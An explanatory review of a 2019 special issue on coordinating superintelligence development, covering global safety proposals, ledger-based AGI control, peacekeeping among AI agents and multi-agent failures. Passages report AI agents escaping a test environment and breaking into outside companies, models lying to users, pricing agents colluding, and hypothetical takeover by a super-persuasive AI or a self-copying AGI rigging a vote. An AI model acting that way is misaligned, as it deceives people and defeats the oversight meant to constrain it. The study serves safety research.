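# "Artificial Superintelligence: Coordination and Strategy": The 2019 Special Issue Edited by Roman Yampolskiy and Allison Duettmann

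## The special issue and the editors' case for coordination

"Artificial Superintelligence: Coordination & Strategy" is a collection of ten papers about how the companies, governments and researchers involved with advanced AI might act together instead of racing one another. The papers came out during 2019 as a special issue of MDPI's open-access journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing*. In April 2020 MDPI reissued them as a 206-page book, *Artificial Superintelligence*, with a preface in which the editors, Roman Yampolskiy and Allison Duettmann, explain why AI safety research should address coordination.

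Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, was then a tenured associate professor at the University of Louisville and director of its Cyber Security Lab. Duettmann coordinated technical programmes at the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that works on AI, cybersecurity and molecular nanotechnology. She researched existential risks, which are dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future.

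Several terms need defining because writers in this field use them loosely. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks humans can do. A superintelligence greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Coordination means arrangements by which separate developers or states act together, for example by slowing down at the same time. Race dynamics are competitive pressures that lead developers to save time by cutting safety work. A singleton is a single decision-making agency with no effective rival at the highest level, whether a world government or one dominant AI. It is the limiting case of coordination, since no separate parties remain to coordinate.

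### From two earlier projects to a call for papers

Yampolskiy had already helped to edit a special issue on superintelligence, for the journal *Informatica* in 2017. In *Guest Editors' Introduction to the Special Issue on "Superintelligence"*, Carey, Maas and colleagues (2017) sorted its seven papers into four on the strategic landscape and three proposing new research. Their topics included suffering on an astronomical scale, AI in life extension and the mammalian roots of human values. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's posted *Call for Papers* had even invited work on genetic engineering and "neural lace-mediated empathy". None of the seven papers was mainly about how rival developers might jointly hold back. Nell Watson, a co-editor in 2017, contributed a paper to the 2019 issue, as did Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, who had both written for the *Informatica* issue.

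The narrower theme came from the Foresight Institute, which held a yearly strategy meeting on AGI. After the 2017 meeting, 72% of survey respondents chose coordination as the next topic. Foresight held a one-day meeting on that topic around the time of the Effective Altruism Global conference of 8–10 June 2018, with participants from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google Brain and safety organisations. Both future editors co-wrote the resulting white paper.

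*Artificial General Intelligence*, by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, compared a race to AGI with the nuclear and space races and concluded that AGI may be harder to manage. Almost nobody wants to launch a nuclear attack, while AGI promises profit. Only governments could afford to compete in nuclear weapons and rockets, whereas AI development was getting cheaper. Satellites can also monitor an enrichment plant or a launch site, but a dangerous AI project looks much like a harmless one. The cost argument holds less well at the frontier now that a handful of companies spend enormous sums on data centres, but dangerous projects are still hard to tell from harmless ones.

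Duettmann then announced the call for papers with a deadline of 31 January 2019, which the journal later moved to 31 May. *Big Data and Cognitive Computing*'s page for the issue lists 29 topics. Many concern the race itself, including scenarios, the actors and their strategies, game theory, historical precedents, and ways to reward or punish actors so that they coordinate. Others cover institutions, including global governance, safety standards and certification, centralised versus decentralised control, openness in research, and "acceptable surveillance strategies". Misuse has several entries (weapons, mass manipulation, bad actors in general), as do forecasting, cybersecurity, algorithmic bias and outreach to decision-makers. A few topics are more speculative, such as smart contracts, prediction markets and the emulation of whole brains in software. The list omits the welfare of AI systems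 and school software, but the finished issue has a paper on each.

### Review, contents and reception

Review was single-blind, so referees knew who the authors were but stayed anonymous themselves. Meng-Leong How's paper arrived on the day of the final deadline and was accepted 53 days later. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) took 61 days, from 16 December 2018 to 15 February 2019, and MDPI has published the whole exchange with the paper's three referees.

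One referee found the draft by Turchin and colleagues "somewhat chaotic and messy" and short of original ideas. Another found "quite a lot that worries me" but still recommended publication. In response to the criticism, Turchin and colleagues shifted the paper's focus from classifying proposals to asking how safety measures for one AI system relate to safety everywhere, and they added a closing section. Many of their replies, however, consist only of "We have done this." One referee asked what a "seed AI" is, a common term in this literature for a system built to improve itself, which suggests that at least one of the three referees came from outside the field.

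The journal's business model is a further worry because it charges a fee for each paper it publishes (1,800 Swiss francs on the call's page as of November 2025). It therefore earns more when it accepts more papers, and special issues bring in more papers. Publishers that rely heavily on special issues often face this complaint. The journal says that referees examine every manuscript thoroughly. The Turchin exchange partly supports this, since the referees plainly read the paper, but the bar for acceptance was not high. Yampolskiy also co-wrote one of the ten papers in the issue he was editing.

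The table lists the ten papers in order of publication. In the table, "digital mind" means a mind that runs as software and might be able to feel, and "distributed ledger" means a record kept on many computers and changed only by agreement among them.

| Author | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ziesche and Yampolskiy | What would society owe to digital minds? | Found a science of AI welfare, modelled on animal welfare science |
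| Umbrello | How can the parties to AI design agree on beneficial AI? | Bring their values into the design process from the start |
| Turchin and colleagues | How can people make every AI safe, not just one? | Prefer safety measures that can scale to the whole world |
| Manheim | What goes wrong when several AI systems interact? | Five kinds of failure, harder to handle than those of a single system |
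| Watson | What if machines became stricter moralists than humans? | They might turn on humanity in order to root out evil |
| Perry and Uuk | How does AI policy actually come about? | Study the policymaking process as well as the ideal policy |
| Yamakawa | Can a society of many AI agents stay at peace? | Yes, with a system that keeps their goals compatible |
| Gruetzemacher | How should one forecast AI that transforms society? | Combine scenario maps with expert judgement |
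| Carlson | Can distributed ledgers keep AGI safe? | Yes, as part of a set of twelve components |
| How | How can schools oversee several AI tutors at once? | Pool the tutors' data in a model that teachers can read |

By November 2025, the journal had counted 75,503 views of the issue, though views are weak evidence that anyone used the ideas. The Foresight Institute promoted the book with two online author events a week apart, one with David Manheim and Nell Watson, introduced by both editors, and the other with Soenke Ziesche and Kristen Carlson. Reviews of the book as a whole, and courses that teach from it, are hard to find. The introduction to How's paper cites six of the issue's other papers in a single sentence, so some of their citations come from within the issue.

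### Three reasons, and what each one needs

Yampolskiy and Duettmann give three reasons for coordination, which they call multiplier effects, pragmatism and urgency. The preface repeats them with little change from the summary of the 2018 white paper.

The argument from multiplier effects starts from the difficulty of building safe AI. This involves ethics, technical alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend) and cybersecurity, all of which take time. If developers could agree to slow down when necessary, all three efforts would benefit at once, hence the "multiplier". The argument holds only if developers can bring about a joint slowdown and the extra time leads to extra safety. A laboratory could instead spend that time making its next model stronger.

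The editors' pragmatic argument is that coordination, though hard, is at least a familiar kind of problem. They point to existing research and earlier high-stakes cases, and add that many of the relevant actors "are already known". This argument depends on AI resembling the earlier cases closely enough for their lessons to apply. The white paper is evidence against that, because Duettmann and colleagues had just listed the ways in which AGI looked like a harder problem than nuclear weapons.

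The list of actors also became outdated. In 2018 the white paper named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two major projects that openly aimed at AGI. Two of the four companies at the centre of the 2026 dispute described below were founded after the issue came out, Anthropic in 2021 and xAI (now SpaceXAI) in 2023. The people involved in 2018 were a better guide to the later field than the companies. Tom Brown, who attended the 2018 meeting for Google Brain, later co-founded Anthropic.

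The editors considered coordination urgent because they saw race dynamics "slowly emerging" among major powers and a window in which to shape relations between them. Their argument assumes that this window will close and that relationships formed early will last after it does. Neither assumption is obviously wrong, but the editors gave no date and no way to tell when the window has closed, so the claim is almost impossible to test. Starting early still makes sense if agreements take years to build.

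### The unilateralist's curse

The editors also hoped that the book, by mapping current work, would help researchers avoid scenarios of the "Unilateralist's Curse". The term comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), which defines it precisely.

Suppose that several agents can each take some step alone, that the step affects everyone, and that all of them want only the common good. Each makes an honest estimate of the step's value, with some random error. If the step is in fact harmful, most will probably see that and hold back. But it takes only one to act, and the one who acts will be whoever has overestimated the value most. If each of N agents has an independent probability p of wrongly judging the step worthwhile, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

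1 − (1 − p)^N.

If five laboratories can each release a harmful system alone, and each independently has a 10% chance of misjudging it, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The chance that at least one releases it is therefore about 41%, even though all five mean well. If they all relied on the same flawed evidence, they would tend to err together, and the chance of a release would fall towards 10%.

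Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity," under which agents in such a situation should become less willing to act alone. They can do this by talking and pooling evidence, or by asking what their own estimate is worth given that everyone else has looked and declined. In their model, where true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents the best threshold rises to 0.54, and with four it reaches 1. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that the historical record does not clearly support them.

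Yampolskiy and Duettmann use the term more loosely, for research efforts that duplicate one another or unknowingly work against one another. This is a real but different problem. Duplication can waste effort without anyone doing harm or misjudging the value of an act. It comes from ignorance of what others are doing, so a map would help. The curse proper can persist even when everyone is fully informed, since people who have read the same papers may still disagree about whether to go ahead.

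Bostrom and colleagues describe a variant that fits the editors' subject better, in which a good outcome needs everyone to take part. Any single agent can then prevent it, so the most pessimistic estimate determines the result. A joint slowdown is such a case. However, a developer may also abandon the slowdown out of self-interest, without any error of judgement, which their model does not cover.

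### The multiplier argument in 2026

When coordination became a pressing question, the developers themselves described the obstacle as self-interest. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement entitled "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for pacing the whole frontier do not yet exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

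This is almost exactly the multiplier argument, though nothing indicates that the signatories took it from the special issue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone may be safer if all slow down, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. Competitive pressure does not prevent every pause. OpenAI paused its own training that summer, after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two outside companies. But that was one company's response to its own accident, which is very different from holding back for years while rivals advance.

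Whether extra time would make AI safer is still an open question, and the answer may depend on when that time comes. One commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks that a year's pause in the days of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have changed nothing, but that six more months might be decisive now because AI agents have made the best safety researchers so much faster. If that is right, coordinating to gain time, as the editors recommended, would have done little for safety in 2019. Their case for preparing early would still stand, since an agreement has to exist before anyone can use it.

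The second premise, that developers can jointly slow down, soon faced a legal challenge. On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to agree on a framework for pacing development, in a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege an illegal agreement among competitors that makes paid subscriptions worth less, and they want to represent all other paying subscribers in the United States.

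The plaintiffs would allow a company to slow down by itself, which the July signatories said competition rules out. They object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, and they cite the July statement as an early sign of this. These are allegations, and public agreement with an essay may fall well short of a contract to restrain trade. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for one. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, which leaves the companies without the official protection Amodei had requested.

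## Three proposals for keeping every advanced AI system safe

Even a lawful slowdown among the leading laboratories would not bind a company that never joined it. Similarly, if one laboratory learns to align its own system perfectly, a rival may not know the method, or may skip it to save time, and the rival's system would still be as dangerous as before. Turchin and colleagues therefore distinguish local solutions, which make one AI system safe, from global solutions, which ensure that no AI system anywhere is dangerous. Aligning a system and "boxing" it (cutting it off from the outside world) are both local solutions. A local solution can become global if a treaty spreads it to everyone, or if the first system that uses it becomes a singleton.

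### Four kinds of global solution

Turchin and colleagues found far fewer global proposals than local ones. They sort the global ones mainly by how many advanced AI systems would exist (none, one or many), with a further group in which humans are part of the AI. They assume that AI above human level is possible this century and that it will arrive in a world with roughly today's politics. One referee objected that the technology might itself overturn capitalism and the present order of states. Turchin and colleagues kept the assumption but stated it openly. It matters a lot because most of their proposals depend on how rival governments would behave.

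**No AI.** Governments could ban advanced AI or control something scarce that its builders need, such as chip factories, of which there were about 200 by the paper's count. Either plan needs an authority that can act everywhere. Turchin and colleagues imagine a UN agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but with much faster and more forceful powers. They concede that this would amount to a world government for containing AI, and that support for it might come only after a spectacular accident. Closing the factories might come too late, because the world may already have enough computers. They reject the whole group of proposals, arguing that giving up the benefits of AI would be unethical and that the pressure to build it is too strong for a ban to hold. Yet they count a world without advanced AI as acceptable on their five-level scale of outcomes,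 which runs from a single surviving human to "infinite good".

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) developed a far more detailed plan of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Turchin and colleagues recall that in the 2000s the institute planned to build the first safe AI itself.

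The draft limits the total arithmetic operations (FLOP) that anyone may use to train a model. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners would also have to keep any cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip averaged 5 × 10^14 operations a second, about half its peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, 16 of them would reach the lower limit in two weeks and the upper one in four years. A small hidden cluster could therefore evade the approval rule, but it would take years to break the ban. The upper limit is strict enough that, by the draft's own figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 exceeded it about fourfold.

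This answers some of the objections from 2019. The coalition would track existing chips as well as new ones, and people could keep using today's models, so they would lose fewer of AI's benefits. Two great powers, rather than a world government, would enforce the treaty with sanctions and could disrupt other countries' projects. The political objection remains, and Scher and colleagues admit that the will for such a treaty does not exist. (The 2026 calls for a slowdown asked for much less.) They also expect inspections to put secrets at risk and accept some danger of authoritarian abuse.

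The draft treaty may be weakest on research. Better algorithms make models more capable for the same amount of training, so the treaty would also have to ban some research, which is much harder for inspectors to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues disagree with Turchin and colleagues mainly about what the alternative to a ban is. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a ban despite its drawbacks, while Turchin and colleagues hope for safer routes to the benefits.

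**One AI.** The first advanced system would prevent anyone from building another. An example is the "AI Nanny" proposed by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a system somewhat more intelligent than humans, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would keep order while people worked out how to build something better. But it would have to stop projects in other countries. If an American system disabled a Chinese one, China could treat that as an act of war, and even announcing the plan would give China a reason to strike first.

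Governments could avoid this by building the Nanny together, but Turchin and colleagues think doing so may require the world government they consider unlikely. They also report Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that making a Nanny safe would mean solving almost every problem of making a self-improving AI safe. Turchin and colleagues respond by proposing a weaker Nanny that relies on a huge store of data and recorded solutions and cannot easily improve itself. It would still have to be strong enough to catch everyone else's AI, and they do not show that a system this limited could be.

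**A net of AIs.** If many advanced systems exist, they might police one another. Turchin and colleagues compare this to the immune system, which can stop a single cancerous cell because the rest of the body is stronger. Their example is an open network of AI teams that share data and results, so that none gets far ahead. A team that stopped sharing would reveal itself, as German physicists did in 1939 when they stopped publishing on uranium. The systems would also have different goals, so a mistake in one system's goals would not determine everyone's future.

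But openness helps a rogue developer as well as the police, and a rogue system might need only one successful attack, for instance with an engineered virus. If the systems have a variety of goals, some of those goals will be bad. Turchin and colleagues cite work by Nick Bostrom and others which found that risk falls when fewer teams compete, and leave open whether the net would last or collapse into war or the rule of one AI.

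**Humans inside AI.** People could also join the AI through brain implants, as uploads (human minds copied into software), or as staff of an organisation that keeps improving itself with AI. An implant or upload leaves no separate machine to align, because there is only one agent and its values started out human. One referee asked how people, who vary so much, could fit inside a much simpler AI, and the authors replied that they had explained this as taking part in human–AI teams.

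The main danger is what Bostrom calls a "second transition", in which a more powerful AI emerges inside the mixed system and no longer needs the people. A person with bad values would also make a bad core for a superintelligence. Uploading was still a long way off.

### Which local solutions can spread?

Turchin and colleagues then ask which ways of making one system safe could spread to the whole world ethically and safely. They pick five, including Comprehensive AI Services, Eric Drexler's proposal for many specialised superhuman tools instead of a single agent with its own aims. The others are human uploads or models of human minds, self-improving organisations, cheap ready-made "robotic mind-bricks" with built-in limits, and AI safety sold as a service, like antivirus software.

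The commercial options are the most persuasive because they need no conqueror and no treaty. Developers want their systems to obey them, so they have a selfish reason to buy a tool that ensures obedience. But selling such a tool would make more AIs obedient, not necessarily safe, because, as Turchin and colleagues admit, a buyer could use it to give an AI a dangerous goal.

For three of the five, they also rely on "AI police" to deal with everyone else: the one-AI group, the net of AIs and the answer to the second transition. Apart from a ban, then, most of their routes lead to surveillance by AI, and the paper says little about how to keep the AI police safe.

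A referee asked what would determine which outcome the world ends up with. According to the paper, it depends mostly on the number of advanced systems, which depends partly on how fast AI improves. The authors therefore leave the final choice open. They also told a referee that they had removed the idea of sending messages to the future and the term "seed AI", but the published abstract still mentions messages to future AI, and "seed AI" remains in a passage about backup copies.

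*Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (Carlson, 2019), another paper in the issue, uses an older chart by Turchin of ways AGI could fail, but this is not evidence that the distinction between local and global solutions caught on. The paper cites a chapter by Yampolskiy and Kaj Sotala for the point that every AGI must be safe.

### Carlson's twelve axioms

Carlson, who worked in the neurosurgery department of a Harvard teaching hospital, reviewed published lists of ways AI could become dangerous. For each danger, Carlson asked which measures would prevent it, adding new ones until the set covered most of the list. The final set has twelve components, which Carlson calls axioms. Many rely on a distributed ledger. In a blockchain, each new block of records carries a mathematical fingerprint of the previous block, so altering an old record would break the chain,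 and the other computers holding the ledger would reject the altered copy.

| Function | Axioms | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling access | Market licences; unique codes for hardware and software; secure digital identity | Let only approved users obtain critical technology |
| Fixing values | Ethics stored on the ledger; a morality of no force or fraud; a control structure with these values at its root | Give AGIs visible values that nobody can secretly change |
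| Enforcing rules | Self-checking components; smart contracts; decentralised applications; an audit trail | Act faster than human supervisors could |
| Rewarding cooperation | Social ostracism; game theory | Cut off AGIs that misbehave and make honesty pay |

A smart contract is a program that automatically carries out the terms of an agreement, as a vending machine does. Carlson thinks these contracts are essential because generations of AGI might follow one another within fractions of a second.

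Carlson calls the set of axioms "necessary and sufficient", but defines "ensuring" safety as reducing the probability of danger as far as possible, which is a much weaker claim. The paper's appendix lists cases with no guaranteed solution, including robots taking every job. Carlson also suggests that a well-designed system of incentives might replace most of the other axioms, in which case they would not be necessary.

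Human developers would first license critical AI technology to one another, then to AGIs, and eventually AGIs would license it among themselves. Carlson prefers a market to government licences and expects states to seize control of AI unless developers organise first. However, a licence stops only people who need to get the technology from its owner, and Carlson's own examples show that people often don't need to. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus ten years apart, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, with some help from spies.

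Under the moral rule, a choice that affects nobody else is moral, and so is any exchange that all parties enter voluntarily, without force or fraud. Carlson prefers this rule to an instruction to maximise happiness because it is easier to check. Maximising happiness requires someone to decide what happiness is and whose counts. However, two willing parties can harm a third, for example by agreeing to build a factory that poisons a river. Carlson says smart contracts should be designed to avoid unintended effects on outsiders, but does not say who would measure those effects.

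Persuasion is harder to deal with. Carlson concedes that the moral rule does not cover a super-persuasive AI, which could get what it wants without lying to anyone. In the appendix, Carlson adds that an AI might gain unlimited control over resources by convincing enough people to trade with it. Because everyone would have consented, the system would record each step towards the takeover as moral.

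### Five hundred voters

Carlson proposes a vote to prevent a singleton. The technology needed for the next generation of AGI would be locked on the ledger until many existing AGIs, for example 500, agreed to its use. An over-optimistic AGI could not go ahead alone, which removes the unilateralist's curse at this step.

The vote works extremely well against independent errors. Suppose the next generation is dangerous, each of the 500 has a 30% chance of wrongly approving it, and a simple majority decides. If their errors are independent, the chance that the majority approves it is below one in 10^18.

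Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that all 500 share a flaw that makes them approve. The chance of a wrong decision rises to about 5%, and adding another 5,000 voters with the same flaw would not lower it.

Shared flaws are quite likely under this scheme because Carlson wants the ledger to give whole classes of AGIs identical ethics, and each generation to pass its values on to the next. The AGIs might also share an interest that humans do not. Carlson hopes that competition will stop them from uniting, but competing AGIs can still agree on how to treat humans.

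### How unhackable is a ledger?

Carlson repeatedly calls records on the ledger "unhackable". This claim depends on cryptography, which proves who authorised an entry and exposes later changes. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. They said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, that the public faces no immediate threat, and that the US government's newer "post-quantum" standards are unaffected. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

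None of this shows that anyone can break a blockchain. Bitcoin's signatures rely on elliptic-curve mathematics, and according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the companies did not say whether their findings affect it. But a ledger meant to restrain AGIs must withstand attackers much better at mathematics than its designers, and AI models have already helped find encryption flaws that had been there all along.

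Newer cryptographic schemes can also be vulnerable. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers at the company used Claude Mythos Preview in July to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack did not affect any system in use. A ledger's users can replace a broken algorithm, but they have to find out in time and agree on the change. That could be difficult in the period Carlson's scheme is meant for, when AGIs outpace human supervision.

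Carlson had already softened the claim in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (2021), which builds on the 2019 scheme. In that version, ledgers and related measures reduce hackability to "acceptably low odds". The paper also adds a way for a weaker party to check a stronger one by asking it questions. Carlson's example is a colour-blind person who holds two wallets and wants to know whether they differ in colour. She switches them at random behind her back and asks someone else which is which. Someone who cannot see a difference has a 50% chance of guessing right each time, so the chance of bluffing through 20 rounds is about one in a million.

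Humans could test the first AGI in a similar way, and each generation of AGI could test the next. This improves on counting votes because the result depends on the answers rather than on how many AGIs approve. But someone must first define "safe" as a property that such questions can test, and Carlson admits that the field has no precise definition of safety. The 2021 paper also keeps the morality of voluntary exchange and presents it as solving all value alignment in principle, which leaves the problem of a super-persuasive AI unsolved.

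### Yamakawa's peaceful society of agents

Hiroshi Yamakawa, of the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative in Japan, hoped that AI could keep the peace among humans. *Peacekeeping Conditions for an Artificial Intelligence Society* (2019) sets three conditions. The AI system must run stably and continuously, it must have a way to intervene in human conflicts on the basis of common values, and humans must agree on a minimum of such values. Yamakawa suggests the UN's Sustainable Development Goals as a candidate for those values, but examines only the stability condition, which matters because an AI peacekeeper made up of many agents would be of little use if they fought one another.

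To study this, Yamakawa imagines sending a group of intelligent agents to terraform an unknown planet (make it habitable for humans). The setting keeps human history and loyalties out of the argument. The agents share one overall goal but have to spread out so that they can react quickly to local conditions and no single disaster destroys them all. Each agent breaks the overall goal into sub-goals that suit its location and equipment. Staying in working order soon becomes a sub-goal too, since a broken agent is useless.

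Conflict can then arise without malice. Agents with similar designs and surroundings understand one another more easily, so they form groups. These groups compete for limited resources and begin to spend effort on attack and defence that should have gone into helping the planet.

Yamakawa argues that peace requires every agent to be able to believe that all the others have socially acceptable goals. There are three barriers to this. The first is that communication links fail, and according to a theorem about distributed systems, the members of a network that keeps working while some links are down cannot all have up-to-date information. The second is that agents differ in design and experience, so two of them may understand the same goal differently. The third is that checking goals against one another takes a great deal of computation. With 1,000 agents and ten sub-goals each, comparing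 every sub-goal with those of every other agent takes nearly 50 million comparisons, not counting the work of resolving conflicts.

Yamakawa proposes a distributed goal-management system. When two agents clash, a third judges whose sub-goal contributes more to the common goal, and both must accept the ruling. Agents also monitor one another and themselves for sub-goals that conflict with the common goal. In an emergency, the system can suspend an agent's actions or shut the agent down. The system assigns jobs such as arbitration to agents that can understand the goals involved. Yamakawa considers the system feasible but says it needs much more research.

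Yamakawa states in a single sentence that the scheme assumes agents act in good faith and never pretend, lie or betray. This assumption removes most of the problem, because an arbitrator needs truthful accounts from both sides and a monitor needs to see an agent's real goals. If agents can lie, a network in which several members are hiding their plans may look peaceful from outside.

The assumption also makes the comparison with humans unfair. Yamakawa argues that people struggle to keep the peace partly because they cannot confirm one another's intentions, which is why almost every nation keeps an army. The agents avoid this problem only because Yamakawa assumes they do not deceive one another. Yet, like humans, they acquire sub-goals of surviving and gathering resources, which Yamakawa says can become excessive, and an agent with such goals may have good reason to lie. Developers cannot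 simply program agents to be honest. Scher and colleagues report that current models, especially those trained to reason at length, tend to lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts.

Yamakawa observes that software can be copied without limit, so counting how many programs agree with an opinion is pointless. This counts against Carlson's vote, because one AGI that made 300 copies of itself would hold a majority among 500 voters. Carlson's identity checks might detect the copies, but they could not make the voters think independently.

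Later work has made little use of the paper, judging by Takahashi's *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), which lists it in the references. Takahashi's article is a translation of a 2018 Japanese paper, so its original argument predates Yamakawa's article. The text cites a "Yamakawa17" on networks of AI systems that nobody can shut down because human activity depends on them, but the only Yamakawa entry in the reference list is the 2019 paper. The two researchers also thank each other in their acknowledgements, so the citation may reflect their acquaintance more than wider influence.

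## Three obstacles: interacting systems, lawmaking and uncertain timing

Carlson and Yamakawa both rely on many AI systems to keep one another in check, so their plans depend on how those systems behave together. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes five ways interacting systems can fail. The special issue published a revised version in April 2019. Two more papers in the issue deal with human obstacles, namely how a government comes to pass a safety law and how anyone can tell when it will need one.

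### Goodhart's law with more than one agent

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had earlier sorted these failures into four kinds, all of which can happen to a single agent, such as a farmer who wants good harvests.

If the farmer picks the field with the highest measured yield, part of that yield is probably measurement error, and next year's harvest will fall short of it (regressional failure). A plan that considers only fertiliser works until the crop has plenty and lack of water limits growth (extremal model insufficiency). Past a certain dose, adding more fertiliser burns the roots and reduces the harvest (extremal regime change). If the farmer notices that good fields have dark green leaves and dyes the leaves green, the harvest doesn't change (causal failure).

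Manheim counts it as a multi-agent failure when an agent that could have done well harms its own results because of what other agents do. This does not require malice. In accidental steering, several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not expect, which leads to one of the four single-agent failures. In 2011, two sellers' pricing programs drove the price of an ordinary biology book on Amazon above $23 million. Michael Eisen, the biologist who spotted it, worked out that one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each full round therefore raised both prices by about 27%, enough to take a $100 book past $23 million in about 52 rounds.

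A coordination failure is a clash between agents whose goals are compatible. Suppose ten laboratories compete for a fixed pot of research money and put equal effort into their applications. Each gets a tenth of the pot whether they all spend a day or a month applying, but the longer applications take time away from research. Manheim adds that coordination "can in general be considered impossible", citing a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. This overstates the theorem. Gibbard proved that any voting scheme with three or more possible outcomes and no dictator will sometimes give a voter a reason to misreport their preferences. Agents with compatible goals may still be able to cooperate.

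The other three failures involve an opponent. Adversarial misalignment means exploiting gaps in a victim's model of the world. A trader might buy shares to start a price rise, knowing that other firms' programs will follow the trend, and then sell to them. In input spoofing, the trader instead posts orders and cancels them, so that the programs react to demand that never existed. Filtering misleads them by hiding real evidence, such as trades made on a private exchange. In goal co-option, the opponent controls the computer that the victim runs on or relies on, and can change the victim's reward, data or output. In Manheim's example, researchers severely weakened a classifier by changing a limited number of labels in its training data.

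One remedy is to make an agent less single-minded, for example by having it choose at random among its best options instead of always taking the top one. Such an agent is less likely to push a system to extremes, but a hostile agent can still exploit it. In Turchin and colleagues' terms, this local solution does not become a global one.

### Why poker is hard

Manheim uses poker to show why modelling other agents is difficult. In Texas Hold'em, each player holds two hidden cards and shares five cards on the table. With P players, the number of possible deals is

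52! / ((47 − 2P)! · 2^P · 5!).

The first two factorials count the ordered ways to deal 2P + 5 cards. Dividing by 2 for each player and by 5! removes orderings that make no difference. The result is about 2.8 × 10^12 deals for two players, 2.5 × 10^15 for three and 2.1 × 10^18 for four. Manheim's figures for three and four players are higher because he divides by 2P instead of 2^P, but this error doesn't undermine the argument.

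With betting, the two-player game has about 10^18 possibilities, even with only three rounds of betting at each stage, according to an analysis Manheim cites. Letting two people bet thus enlarges the game roughly as much as adding two more players who never bet. Bets are also hard to interpret, because a bet reveals something about a player's hidden cards but may be a bluff. A good player has to judge what the others hold, whether they are trying to mislead, and how they will interpret the next bet.

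When the paper came out, AI had reached superhuman play only against a single opponent. Three months later, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player no-limit Hold'em. Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself and did not adapt to individual opponents. A program can therefore win without a detailed model of each rival, at least when the rules are fixed and nobody can tamper with the game, which is not guaranteed in markets or computer networks.

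Manheim argued that these failures are "in some senses unavoidable" because every model is a simplification, and no agent can fully model others that are modelling it in turn. This proves that there will be errors, but not that they will be large. Manheim accepted that the failures so far had been "minimally disruptive", but expected worse ones as agents became more sophisticated.

### What later work took from Manheim

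Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call Manheim's paper the "most similar report to ours". They cite it, along with other work, for the point that aligning each AI with its owner does not prevent conflict if the owners' interests diverge. They sort failures by the agents' incentives into miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion, where agents cooperate although people want them to compete. They did not base this classification on Manheim's because they think over-optimisation cannot account for every risk.

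Collusion is the clearest gap in Manheim's scheme. Hammond and colleagues, for example, discuss pricing software in the German petrol market. If such programs learn to keep prices high, customers lose but the sellers gain, so no agent has failed by Manheim's definition.

Hammond and colleagues also illustrated coordination failure with a driving experiment. They trained one language model to move right for emergency vehicles, as drivers do in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. When paired in a simulation, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The experiment shows that two systems can each follow a sensible rule and still block an ambulance, but it provides little evidence of how often this would happen on real roads, because the researchers deliberately taught the models conflicting rules.

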